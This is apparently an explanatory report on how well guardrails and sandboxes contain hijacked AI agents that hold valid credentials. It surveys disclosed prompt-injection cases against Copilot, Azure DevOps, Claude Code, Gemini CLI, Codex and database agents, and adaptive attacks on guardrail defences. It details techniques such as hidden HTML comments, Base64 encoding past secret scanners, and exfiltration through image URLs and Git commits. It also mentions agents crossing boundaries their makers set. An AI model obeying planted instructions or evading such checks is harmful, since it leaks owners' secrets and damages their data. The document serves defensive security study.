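# How well guardrails and sandboxes contain a compromised AI agent that holds valid credentials

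## A hijacked agent and the authority it holds

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools such as a file system, a command line, an email account or a web client. An agent needs access to do useful work, and its valid credentials are usually its owner's login sessions, keys, tokens and file permissions. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents as the most prominent case, since developers routinely provide them with a repository (a project's store of files), a shell (a command line that can run other programs) and a network connection.

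Agents also read a lot of text their owners did not write, including web pages, emails, documentation and the output of other programs. An attacker who plants instructions in that text can sometimes take over the agent and use the owner's access. Two common defences are guardrails and sandboxes. A guardrail judges text or proposed actions by their meaning, usually with a trained model, so it sometimes makes mistakes. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and addresses a process can reach, at the level of the operating system or the network. How much harm a hijacked agent can still do despite these defences depends on how the agent works and on the information available to each defence when it makes a decision.

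### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or send a request itself. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, does that.

When a developer asks a coding agent to upload a status report to the company's reporting service, the harness combines standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the developer's request, and sends the text to the model. The model returns a tool call, a short structured string that names a tool and its arguments, such as a call to read the README file. The harness parses the string, applies any permission rules the developer has configured, and runs the call. It then adds the README's contents to the earlier text and sends everything to the model, which proposes the next call. After a few rounds, the agent has read the project's files, written the report and sent it. The model then returns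 a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports experiments on a small agent of this kind, with five tools for listing, reading and writing files, running shell commands and sending web requests, and a limit of ten model responses per task.

The harness runs each call with the owner's credentials, so the operating system and any remote service treat the action as the owner's. Every tool result also becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next call. Malicious text in a tool result can therefore lead the model to act with the owner's authority.

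### Instructions planted in data

The model's input includes text from both the developer and whoever wrote the README. The harness can put markers around the file, and the model's makers can train it to prioritize the developer's words, but both measures only change how likely the model is to follow one piece of text over another.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database never executes a value. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that inside the model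 there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers try to detect planted instructions, train models to prioritise instructions over data, and highlight which text is data. In his view, these methods all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it, and prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The supporting evidence is that attackers kept defeating such defences in image classifiers and have kept defeating them in language models without much extra effort. This is good evidence about existing models, but it does not prove that nobody could build a model that keeps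 instructions and data apart.

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and people at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first account of the indirect form, in which the attacker never uses the application directly but plants text where it will later retrieve it. They tested attacks on mock assistants built on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory. One planted email made the assistant forward the same text to the user's contacts, so that it spread like a worm. Another injection made the assistant fetch new commands from the attacker's server. A third made it save part of the attack in its memory, and after a reset the assistant reinfected itself when the user asked it to look up the last conversation. They also steered Bing Chat, a real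 product, with text hidden in the comments of a web page open beside it. This method got instructions past Bing Chat's filters that would normally have been caught in the chat window.

The attacker often had to state only a goal, and the model worked out the steps. The demonstrations established that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed, since the mock assistants' tools returned prepared content and Greshake and colleagues reported examples without success rates. Their injections into a code-completion tool worked in small cases but lost much of their effect inside larger applications.

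### A confused deputy with valid credentials

Access control checks who is making a request (authentication) and whether that person may do what the request asks (authorisation). A hijacked agent passes both checks because it presents the owner's real token and requests something the owner has permission to do. The attacker does not need to steal a password or exploit a bug. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which studies scientific computing clusters, calls such an agent a "hijacked authorized agent".

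Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

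Hardy finds that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It could reject the billing file's name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He favours capabilities, objects that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The staff give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and the user supplies one for the debugging output, so the compiler never has to look up a bare name under the wrong authority.

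An agent that follows a planted README is in the same position as the compiler. The README's author may have no right to read the developer's files or send anything to the reporting service, but the agent has both rights and uses them on the author's behalf. The compiler was easier to fix because it wrote its two files for distinct purposes, and a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In an agent, a single model working from a single text fills in the arguments of every call, so there is no obvious place to attach separate authority. For this reason, David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, since they cannot rule it out, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

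### Prevention, containment and how to measure them

Preventing compromise means keeping the agent from following planted instructions, while containment means limiting what it can do once it follows them. According to David C, defenders should plan for the worst damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Containment draws on ideas from the 1970s. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) asked how to stop a program from transmitting information to any program except its caller. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, uses "confinement" in much the same sense, for letting a borrowed program work on data but not release it. Two of the tutorial's eight design principles for protection mechanisms bear directly on agents. Least privilege requires every program to run with the smallest set of permissions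 its job needs. Complete mediation requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies complete mediation to agents by requiring a trusted component, called a reference monitor, that intercepts every request from the untrusted part of the system to anything protected and that no request can bypass. The model belongs to the untrusted part, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs as untrusted.

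Least privilege is the harder of the two to apply. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions at installation. An agent is given its task in a sentence, and the task may change halfway through, so a person or a program has to work out from that sentence which permissions the agent needs.

Hempel and colleagues argue that containment must send every effect of the agent on the outside world through a monitor and then decide which effects to release. They guarantee the first part even for a fully hostile agent, assuming that the monitor and its host computer work correctly and that the monitored channels are the only ways out, apart from the link to the model's provider, which they trust. They do not guarantee the second part, because it depends on what the user wanted, which people can rarely write down completely in advance. They consider isolation necessary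 but not sufficient, because a hijacked agent can do harm within the access it was given.

Researchers score defences on two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence in place. Both are needed because a defence that blocks every action has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero. Hempel and colleagues report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts agents in simulated tool environments. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time. Their full system, which can hold back a doubtful action and decide on it later, cut this to 2.7% and completed 85.1% of the legitimate tasks. A strict version that refused every doubtful action was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of the tasks.

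An agent can also do well on one of the two scores and badly on the other in a single run, because it may finish the user's task and leak a secret on the way. A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defense works if the attack also fails against an undefended agent. Singh and Srinivasa stress this about their own experiments, in which some planted instructions had no effect even with every control switched off.

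### Guardrails and sandboxes

A guardrail on tool calls checks each call after the model proposes it and before the harness runs it. (Other guardrails scan incoming text before it reaches the model.) A sandbox acts later, when the call is running and a process tries to open a file or a connection. Singh and Srinivasa list the information available at each of these points for their coding agent's actions.

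| Action | Available to a guardrail | Available to a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path as written in the call | The file to which the path leads |
| Write a file | The path as written in the call | The write permissions on the directories involved |
| Send a web request | The name of the service and the body of the request | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The command as written | The files and network connections that the command tries to use |

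A path in a tool call may be an alias for a protected file. The guardrail checks only the alias, while the operating system follows it to the real file and can refuse the write. Scripts are a bigger problem for guardrails. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a defence that works on the requests programs make to the operating system. It points out that checks on prompts and tool calls miss attacks that appear only during execution, such as when a harmless-looking command starts a malicious script. A sandbox restricts the script as it would any other program.

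Sandboxes also have gaps. A sandbox that filters traffic by destination can't distinguish a request that carries a report from one that carries a password. Whoever configures the sandbox must also predict which resources the agent's tasks will need, because the work fails if the rules are too narrow, and an attacker can use any access beyond what the tasks require.

A check's effectiveness also depends on whether it uses the information available to it. A developer can put a fixed rule, such as a list of approved addresses, in the guardrail's position instead of a trained model. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but it covers only the fields its author thought to include. It may check a request's address and ignore the body, even when the body is available.

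### A secret in an approved upload

Suppose the project in the status-report task has a README with a planted paragraph, worded like ordinary team policy. It requires every report to include the contents of the environment file, supposedly so that the reporting service can match the report to a build. The environment file, usually named `.env`, holds a program's settings, and often its passwords and access keys. The agent reads the README, reads `.env`, and sends the report and the secret together to the approved service, which should not have the secret. Singh and Srinivasa wrote several versions of this task, including one with the planted text in a README and another with it in a guide for contributors.

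Several checks could miss this attack. The service accepts the login because the token is valid. File permissions do not help, because a coding agent has ordinary reasons to read configuration files, and Singh and Srinivasa allowed the read in their experiments for that reason. A guardrail that scans the README would have to distinguish this paragraph from the legitimate instructions that fill most READMEs. A rule about destinations allows the request because the address is the right one. A person asked to confirm the upload may see only a status report going to the usual place.

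A guardrail that examines the body of the request has a real chance of catching the secret if it recognises the form the agent sends it in. A line copied whole from `.env` is easy to match, but the value alone, or the whole file re-encoded as a string of letters and digits, is harder.

A sandbox with no network connection stops the leak, but it also blocks the report, so the task fails. The developer may then add a broker, a trusted process outside the sandbox that sends approved requests on the agent's behalf. If the broker checks only the address and not the content, the report gets through but the secret can go with it, as happened when Singh and Srinivasa tried this arrangement.

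Information-flow control instead labels data by source and secrecy, and uses the labels to decide where the data can go. If everything derived from `.env` carried a label that barred it from the reporting service, the request would be blocked regardless of its wording or encoding. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this is difficult because a language model mixes all its inputs, which makes it hard to tell which of them a given piece of output came from.

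## Disclosures and incidents in deployed agents

Researchers have found that agents in products from several large companies can leak data through actions they are allowed to take, as in the status-report example. In most public cases, a researcher tried the attack on a test system or a vendor's own project and reported it to the vendor. Criminals have used the same methods at least once to steal a credential. Most of the affected systems had some defence, but these defences failed for different reasons.

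### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the employee's email, documents and chats. In June 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, disclosed an attack on Copilot named EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send the employee an email, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and placed its text in the model's input beside internal documents. The email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in that input and write it into the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image to display the answer, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

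Microsoft had three controls that could have stopped this. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but it missed Aim Labs' email, which was worded as advice to its human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. The other two controls were fixed rules with gaps. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common Markdown link format. The web page also limited the domains from which the browser could load images, but the allowed domains included Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on request, so Aim Labs sent the data through one of them.

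Copilot could read the employee's files and display an answer, and the browser then sent the data out, so Copilot needed no tool for sending data. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

### A code reviewer's agent in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, reviewing changes and running builds. Microsoft also provides a server that connects agents to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes an attack that Manifold Security disclosed in July 2026. In the attack, a contributor to one project uses a reviewer's agent to read another project.

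The attacker submits a pull request (a proposed code change) and hides instructions in an HTML comment in its description. Human reviewers do not see the comment on the web page, but the server passes the full description to the agent. In Manifold's demonstration, a reviewer asked an agent to look at the pull request. The agent started a build in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the attacker could not open, and posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read it. Azure DevOps allowed each step because the reviewer had permission to do it. Manifold got the same result with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

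Microsoft had already written a guardrail for this kind of attack using spotlighting, which wraps outside text in markers to help the model distinguish data from instructions. Microsoft had applied it to the tools that return wiki pages and build logs, but not to the tool that returns a pull request. The Hacker News checked the source code on 21 July and found that the pull request tool still lacked it. Even with spotlighting on that tool, the attack might have worked.

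The demonstration also depended on the agent running its tools without asking for approval. With approval prompts switched on, the reviewer might have noticed that a code review was starting a build in an unrelated project. The attack also required the reviewer to have broader access than the attacker, which Manifold considers normal because reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they review.

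Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and did not say whether it would change the code. It advised customers to limit access to projects and to review proposed changes before giving them to an AI tool. Reviewing a change offers little protection when the review page hides the malicious text. Limiting access would help more, because a token restricted to the project under review could not have opened the other project's wiki. An agent that reviews code also has little need to start builds. By late July, no public report described anyone using the attack outside Manifold's tests.

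Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar attack in May 2025, when it used a public GitHub issue to make an agent read a private repository and publish its contents. The programmer Simon Willison cited that case when he named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. EchoLeak also combined all three, using the image request to send data out.

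### Return-to-tool attacks on database agents

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, uses the name "return-to-tool" for attacks in which planted instructions make an agent use its authorised tools against whoever it works for. Park compares this with return-oriented programming, an older technique in which an attacker strings together pieces of code already present in the victim's program. The agent's approved tools correspond to those pieces of code.

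TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* reports three demonstrations that Trend Micro's research group ran on systems it built to resemble common business deployments. In the first, a customer-support agent read tickets from a PostgreSQL database and replied in comments that customers could see. Its account could also read a table of login tokens and keys. An attacker's ticket, worded like an internal procedure, told the agent to look up the tokens and write them into the comments. The agent did this in two database queries, and the attacker could then read the tokens by opening the ticket.

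The agent reached the database through an MCP server that was advertised as read-only but had a known bug. The server opened a read-only transaction, which is a group of commands the database handles together, and then passed on the agent's query as a single string that could contain several commands. If one of them closed the transaction, the commands after it ran without the read-only restriction. The server's maintainers had retired it in July 2025, and the software company Datadog published the bug a month later. A packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads stayed on Docker Hub, a public library of software packages, until Docker removed it following TrendAI's report in January 2026.

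TrendAI argues that the bug was harmless in practice before agents were in use, because no employee would type such a query by accident. An agent might, because it may follow whatever instructions a ticket contains. However, the attack may not have needed the bug, because the agent's job was to post replies that customers could read, and any legitimate means of posting them could also have carried the tokens.

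In the second demonstration, the agent had permission to write to the database because its job was to set a priority on each new ticket. It ran on a schedule with nobody watching. The attacker used the public support form to submit a ticket with instructions to encrypt every customer's email address, using the database's own encryption functions and a passphrase the attacker had chosen. The agent turned on those functions, overwrote the addresses and set the ticket's priority as usual. It reported nothing unusual in its final message because it had standing instructions not to explain database operations. Customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords. The company might be able to recover the passphrase from the database's log of changes, but only if it had kept the log long enough.

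TrendAI needed seven versions of the ticket before the attack worked reliably, and wrote them with help from ChatGPT, which had refused at first. It reproduced the attack on six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Their makers have since released successors to all six.

The third demonstration simulated a bank's identity check for new customers. The customer uploads a picture of a passport, a program converts the picture to text, and an agent extracts the name, date of birth and other fields into a database. The customer then sees the result on a web page and confirms it. TrendAI hid a note in the passport picture saying that the record was incomplete and needed details from other recent passports. The agent read other customers' records and copied them into the issuing authority field of the attacker's record, which the confirmation page then displayed to the attacker.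 The agent chose which tools to use, as the note did not name any.

According to Park, nothing in attacks like these triggers the usual defences. A web application firewall scans incoming traffic for hostile strings, but a support ticket is ordinary prose. A container separates the agent from other software, but the attack happens between the agent and its own database. Database permissions admit the agent because its account is valid, and they normally control access to tables, not individual rows. Park and TrendAI base this on how the defences work and do not report trials of particular monitoring products. A monitor configured for the agent's job might well have flagged a ticket-sorting agent that rewrote the whole customer table.

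Tighter permissions would also have prevented some of the damage. The agent in the second demonstration needed to change one field on a ticket, yet its account could install database functions and overwrite customer records. The passport case is harder to fix this way, because the agent had good reason to write to the table that held everyone's passports. PostgreSQL can restrict access row by row if an administrator writes the rules, but that demonstration used SQLite, a simpler database with no built-in user permissions.

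### Coding agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test and publish software. Many companies now run coding agents in their pipelines to sort bug reports and review pull requests. On a public GitHub repository, anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request), and the agent may read it before a person does. The same pipeline often holds the credentials needed to change the code or publish a release.

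Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that the agents ran in their default configurations and that Meged demonstrated the attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says planted instructions were "just the delivery mechanism". He attributes the flaws to the harness, where one part approved an action and another used the result without checking whether the approval still made sense.

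Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs the Claude Code agent in GitHub pipelines. Its harness approved certain commands because they appeared only to read data, then by default posted their output on a public page. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they made secrets public. Anthropic fixed each vulnerability that Meged reported, and he used each fix to work out where to look next. In the last round, he recovered secrets without connecting to an outside server, writing anything or leaving a log entry.

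Other researchers found flaws in the same product. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an attacker could compromise repositories that used it, including Anthropic's own. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker only had to open one issue, and an attack on Anthropic's repository could have spread malicious code to other projects that used the product. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days of RyotaK's report in January and hardened the product further during the spring. Microsoft (2026) also found that the product could expose a pipeline's secrets when the agent read untrusted text from GitHub.

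Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, had two faults. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of the public advisory from 24 April, gives them the maximum severity score of 10.0. Aikido (2026) explains that when Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in. It could therefore load settings from a stranger's pull request before anyone had approved them. Novee, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), said those settings could run commands on the host computer before the agent's sandbox started. The attacker did not need to manipulate the model, because the harness loaded the malicious settings itself.

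The other fault affected a mode in which Gemini CLI approves tool calls automatically. Operators could list the tools and commands the agent was allowed to use, but the harness did not fully enforce the list, so the agent could still run dangerous shell commands. Meged had used the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for pipelines that handle untrusted text.

Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* reports that researchers at Pillar Security planted instructions that made Gemini send out GitHub credentials, which it read from a file saved by an earlier step of the pipeline. The researchers used those credentials to start another job, which eventually gave them permission to change Gemini CLI's source code. Pillar demonstrated the full attack on 20 April, and by 24 April Google had released a fix that changed which folders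 the program trusts and how it applies the list of permitted tools.

The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex protected a list of important files and folders. But in pipelines where several stages shared a workspace, one stage could write to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and the next stage would load the file as trusted. An attacker who hijacked the first stage could pass instructions to the second without breaking out of the sandbox. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that OpenAI tightened its repository's pipelines and changed its documentation to describe AGENTS.md as untrusted input.

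Meged recommends checking again when a later step uses a command's output. Reading a file is safe if the output stays inside the pipeline, but a second check is needed before the output appears on a public page. He also notes that all three companies had built substantial defences, and that paying a bounty for each bug can make a recurring design problem look like a series of separate, solved bugs.

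### Three controls around GitHub's agent

One attack got past all three controls running on GitHub's Copilot agent. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes work by security researcher Aonan Guan, who collaborated with a team at Johns Hopkins University. Guan hid the attack's instructions in an HTML comment in a GitHub issue, and the attack began when a user assigned the issue to Copilot.

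The first control kept secrets out of the shell where the agent ran commands. But the program that started the shell still held them in memory, and the agent could read them with an ordinary system command that lists running programs. The second control scanned the agent's output for secrets. The agent evaded it by encoding them in Base64, a standard way to write data as text. The third control was a firewall that limited network connections. The agent saved the encoded secrets to the repository with Git, the tool that tracks code changes. The firewall allowed this because the agent needed Git for its normal work.

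The attack exposed four credentials. Separating the shell more fully from its parent program would have closed the first gap, and a scanner that decoded Base64 would have closed the second. The third is harder to close because a coding agent needs to save code to be useful. GitHub described the finding as a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid Guan $500.

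Guan used simpler versions of the attack on two other agents. A malicious pull request title made Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review post two keys in a comment as if they were review findings. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own access key in a similar way. The attacker could collect the keys from GitHub, so needed no server to receive them.

### Attacks by criminals and incidents without an attacker

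The same kind of attack has also happened outside a demonstration. According to a second-hand account by Vaughan (2026), attackers targeted Cline, a coding agent used by thousands of developers, in February 2026. They planted instructions in the title of an issue on Cline's GitHub repository, where Cline used Claude Code to sort new issues automatically. Through that agent, the attackers stole the token for publishing Cline's package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and released an unauthorised version.

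RyotaK also says attackers had exploited variants of the configuration mistakes in *Poisoning Claude Code* before its publication in June 2026.

Criminals also plant instructions for agents on ordinary web pages. A 2026 Google study of public web pages reportedly found that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is evidence of growing interest among attackers, but a count of pages doesn't measure how often they cause harm. A planted page does harm only if an agent reads it, follows its instructions and has access worth abusing.

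OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had incidents in 2026 in which their own agents crossed boundaries the companies had set. No outside attacker had hijacked those agents, so the incidents are not evidence about planted instructions, but they are relevant to how well isolation contains a capable agent. Agents can also leak credentials by mistake.

### Why cases do not give a failure rate

A working demonstration proves that a failure is possible and usually shows its cause. It is weak evidence of how often the same attack would work elsewhere, because researchers choose promising targets, revise their attacks until one succeeds and publish the successes. Companies rarely publish the attacks their defences stopped. The result also depends on the conditions of the demonstration, such as the missing approval prompts in the Azure DevOps case.

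Even a large number of trials can leave an attack's success rate unclear. In the passport demonstration, TrendAI tried 200 planted notes on each of 13 models (2,600 runs) and reported that most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data at least once. This result doesn't distinguish a model that leaked in one of its 200 runs from a model that leaked in all of them. Even a low rate would matter for a service with a public upload form, since an attacker could keep submitting new passports until one worked.

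Tenet Security, a company that secures AI agents, reported an 85% success rate for an attack on popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes how Tenet sent fake error reports to Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's public key, which developers routinely include in the code of their web pages. When a developer asked an agent to fix recent errors, the agent read the fake report and ran the command in it with the developer's permissions. Tenet said the attack worked even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data.

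The 85% figure applies to one carefully designed attack, in which the malicious text looked like Sentry's own advice. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys, but an exposed key leads to a hijacking only if the organisation has an agent that reads the error reports and can run commands. To find out how often a defence holds, researchers have to repeat the same attacks with and without it and count both the failures and the successes. They can do this by rebuilding disclosures as tests, as they have done with ten involving coding agents.

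## Adaptive attacks on guardrails

An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it repeatedly against the specific defence it faces. For example, an attacker who sees one planted email fail can reword it and try again, keeping whatever came closest to working. Tests that replay a fixed set of attacks don't show how well a guardrail withstands this. Many guardrails that stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones, often within a few dozen attempts. Some models released in 2026 resist adaptive attacks far better, though the published tests differ a lot in how hard the attackers tried.

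### Four kinds of guardrail

The easiest guardrails to add are changes to the prompt. Spotlighting, which Microsoft used in its Azure DevOps server, puts markers around outside text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads the real task last. Neither requires any training, but both depend on the model following these cues.

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore planted instructions and do what the user asked, using examples of such instructions that they collect or generate. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two academic defences, work this way. Developers hope that a model trained on enough known attacks will also resist new ones.

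A detector is a separate model that classifies text as safe or malicious. If it flags a document, the harness can withhold the document from the agent or remove the suspicious part. Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google offers a proprietary detector called Model Armor. Detectors are popular partly because an operator can add one without changing the agent's model.

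The last kind of guardrail uses a hidden test. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the document instead. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, text in the tool results probably caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

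Prompt wording and training make the agent's model less likely to obey planted text. Detectors and hidden tests add a check outside the model. All four defenses depend on how a trained model responds to text.

### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Most of the evidence on these guardrails comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools for banking, Slack messages, travel booking and office work. Each scenario combines a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a scenario in which the user asks the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to Alice. The attacker has planted text on the article's web page, and succeeds if the agent sends Alice a phishing link. *AutoPI* uses a version of the benchmark with 949 pairs of user and injection tasks.

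After each run, AgentDojo uses a program to check the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites this check as a reason for using the benchmark, because a model sometimes claims to have made a tool call that it never made. The benchmark measures whether the agent reached one chosen goal, not how much further damage it could have done with the same access.

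AgentDojo includes a standard attack called "important instructions". It presents the attacker's goal as an authoritative note, written in the user's name, that the agent must deal with before it continues. Most of the fixed-attack figures below come from this attack. A detector can learn to recognise such a note without being good at recognising malicious instructions in general.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

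*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argued that developers had tested their defences too gently, using either fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack software with little computing power. Computer security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

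They used four methods, each of which repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write the next ones:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal parameters to estimate which changes to the text would make the desired output more likely. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable for language models and tried them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own results. The attacking model had five rounds to improve each attempt, in 32 separate sessions per example.
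- Search keeps a pool of promising texts. One language model rewrites them and another rates from 1 to 10 how close each came to working. The search could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario.
- Human attackers competed in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text.

Nasr and colleagues did not try every method on every defence. They picked the ones they thought most likely to work.

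Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against it, and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The table gives more detailed AgentDojo results. The agent's model is Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except MetaSecAlign's, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

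| Defence | Fixed attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
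| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

(The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. The 5% for MetaSecAlign is Nasr and colleagues' own measurement, against the 2% its developers reported.)

Several of these defences did little even against the fixed attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The 1% figure for spotlighting comes from a test that added it to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack well. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search beat the undefended model 75% of the time. A near-zero success rate for fixed attacks may therefore reflect the model rather than the guardrail.

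The search beat three of the four detectors at least 90% of the time. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary company policy. One claimed that anyone who reschedules a meeting must log the change by deleting a certain file. Another presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. This framing also defeats prompt sandwiching, because repeating the user's request gives the agent more reason to complete the step. A detector strict enough to flag such text would also flag many real policies.

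The attack on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because it happened to produce texts that triggered the malicious tool call in the normal run but not in the summarising run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon produced a more direct attack, which added a sentence telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the planted instructions. The success rate rose to 95%.

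The tests of Data Sentinel and StruQ were simpler, and the model used no tools. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to pass the secret-key check and make the model do a different task, such as spotting spam when the user wanted to know whether a text was positive or negative. The attack redefined the task and passed the check every time. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, and again succeeded every time.

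The two remaining defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model. Attacks on each succeeded at least 96% of the time. These results support the general argument about testing, but they are only indirect evidence about hijacked agents. The survey *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a planted instruction as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety policy. That definition excludes attacks that merely redirect a task the agent has permission to do, which include many of the attacks described earlier.

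Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the benchmarks and goals differ. Even the AgentDojo results are not strictly comparable. The Protect AI detector sometimes misclassified the attacker's target secret as an attack and removed it, so they left those goals out of its score. They ran their AgentDojo attacks on 80 selected scenarios.

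Nasr and colleagues' main result, a success rate above 90% for most defences, also depends on the model. When GPT-5 Mini had one of the added defences, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. They think a larger budget would raise these rates, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

As a group, people were more reliable attackers than the automated search. At least one participant eventually succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people could try a scenario but the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

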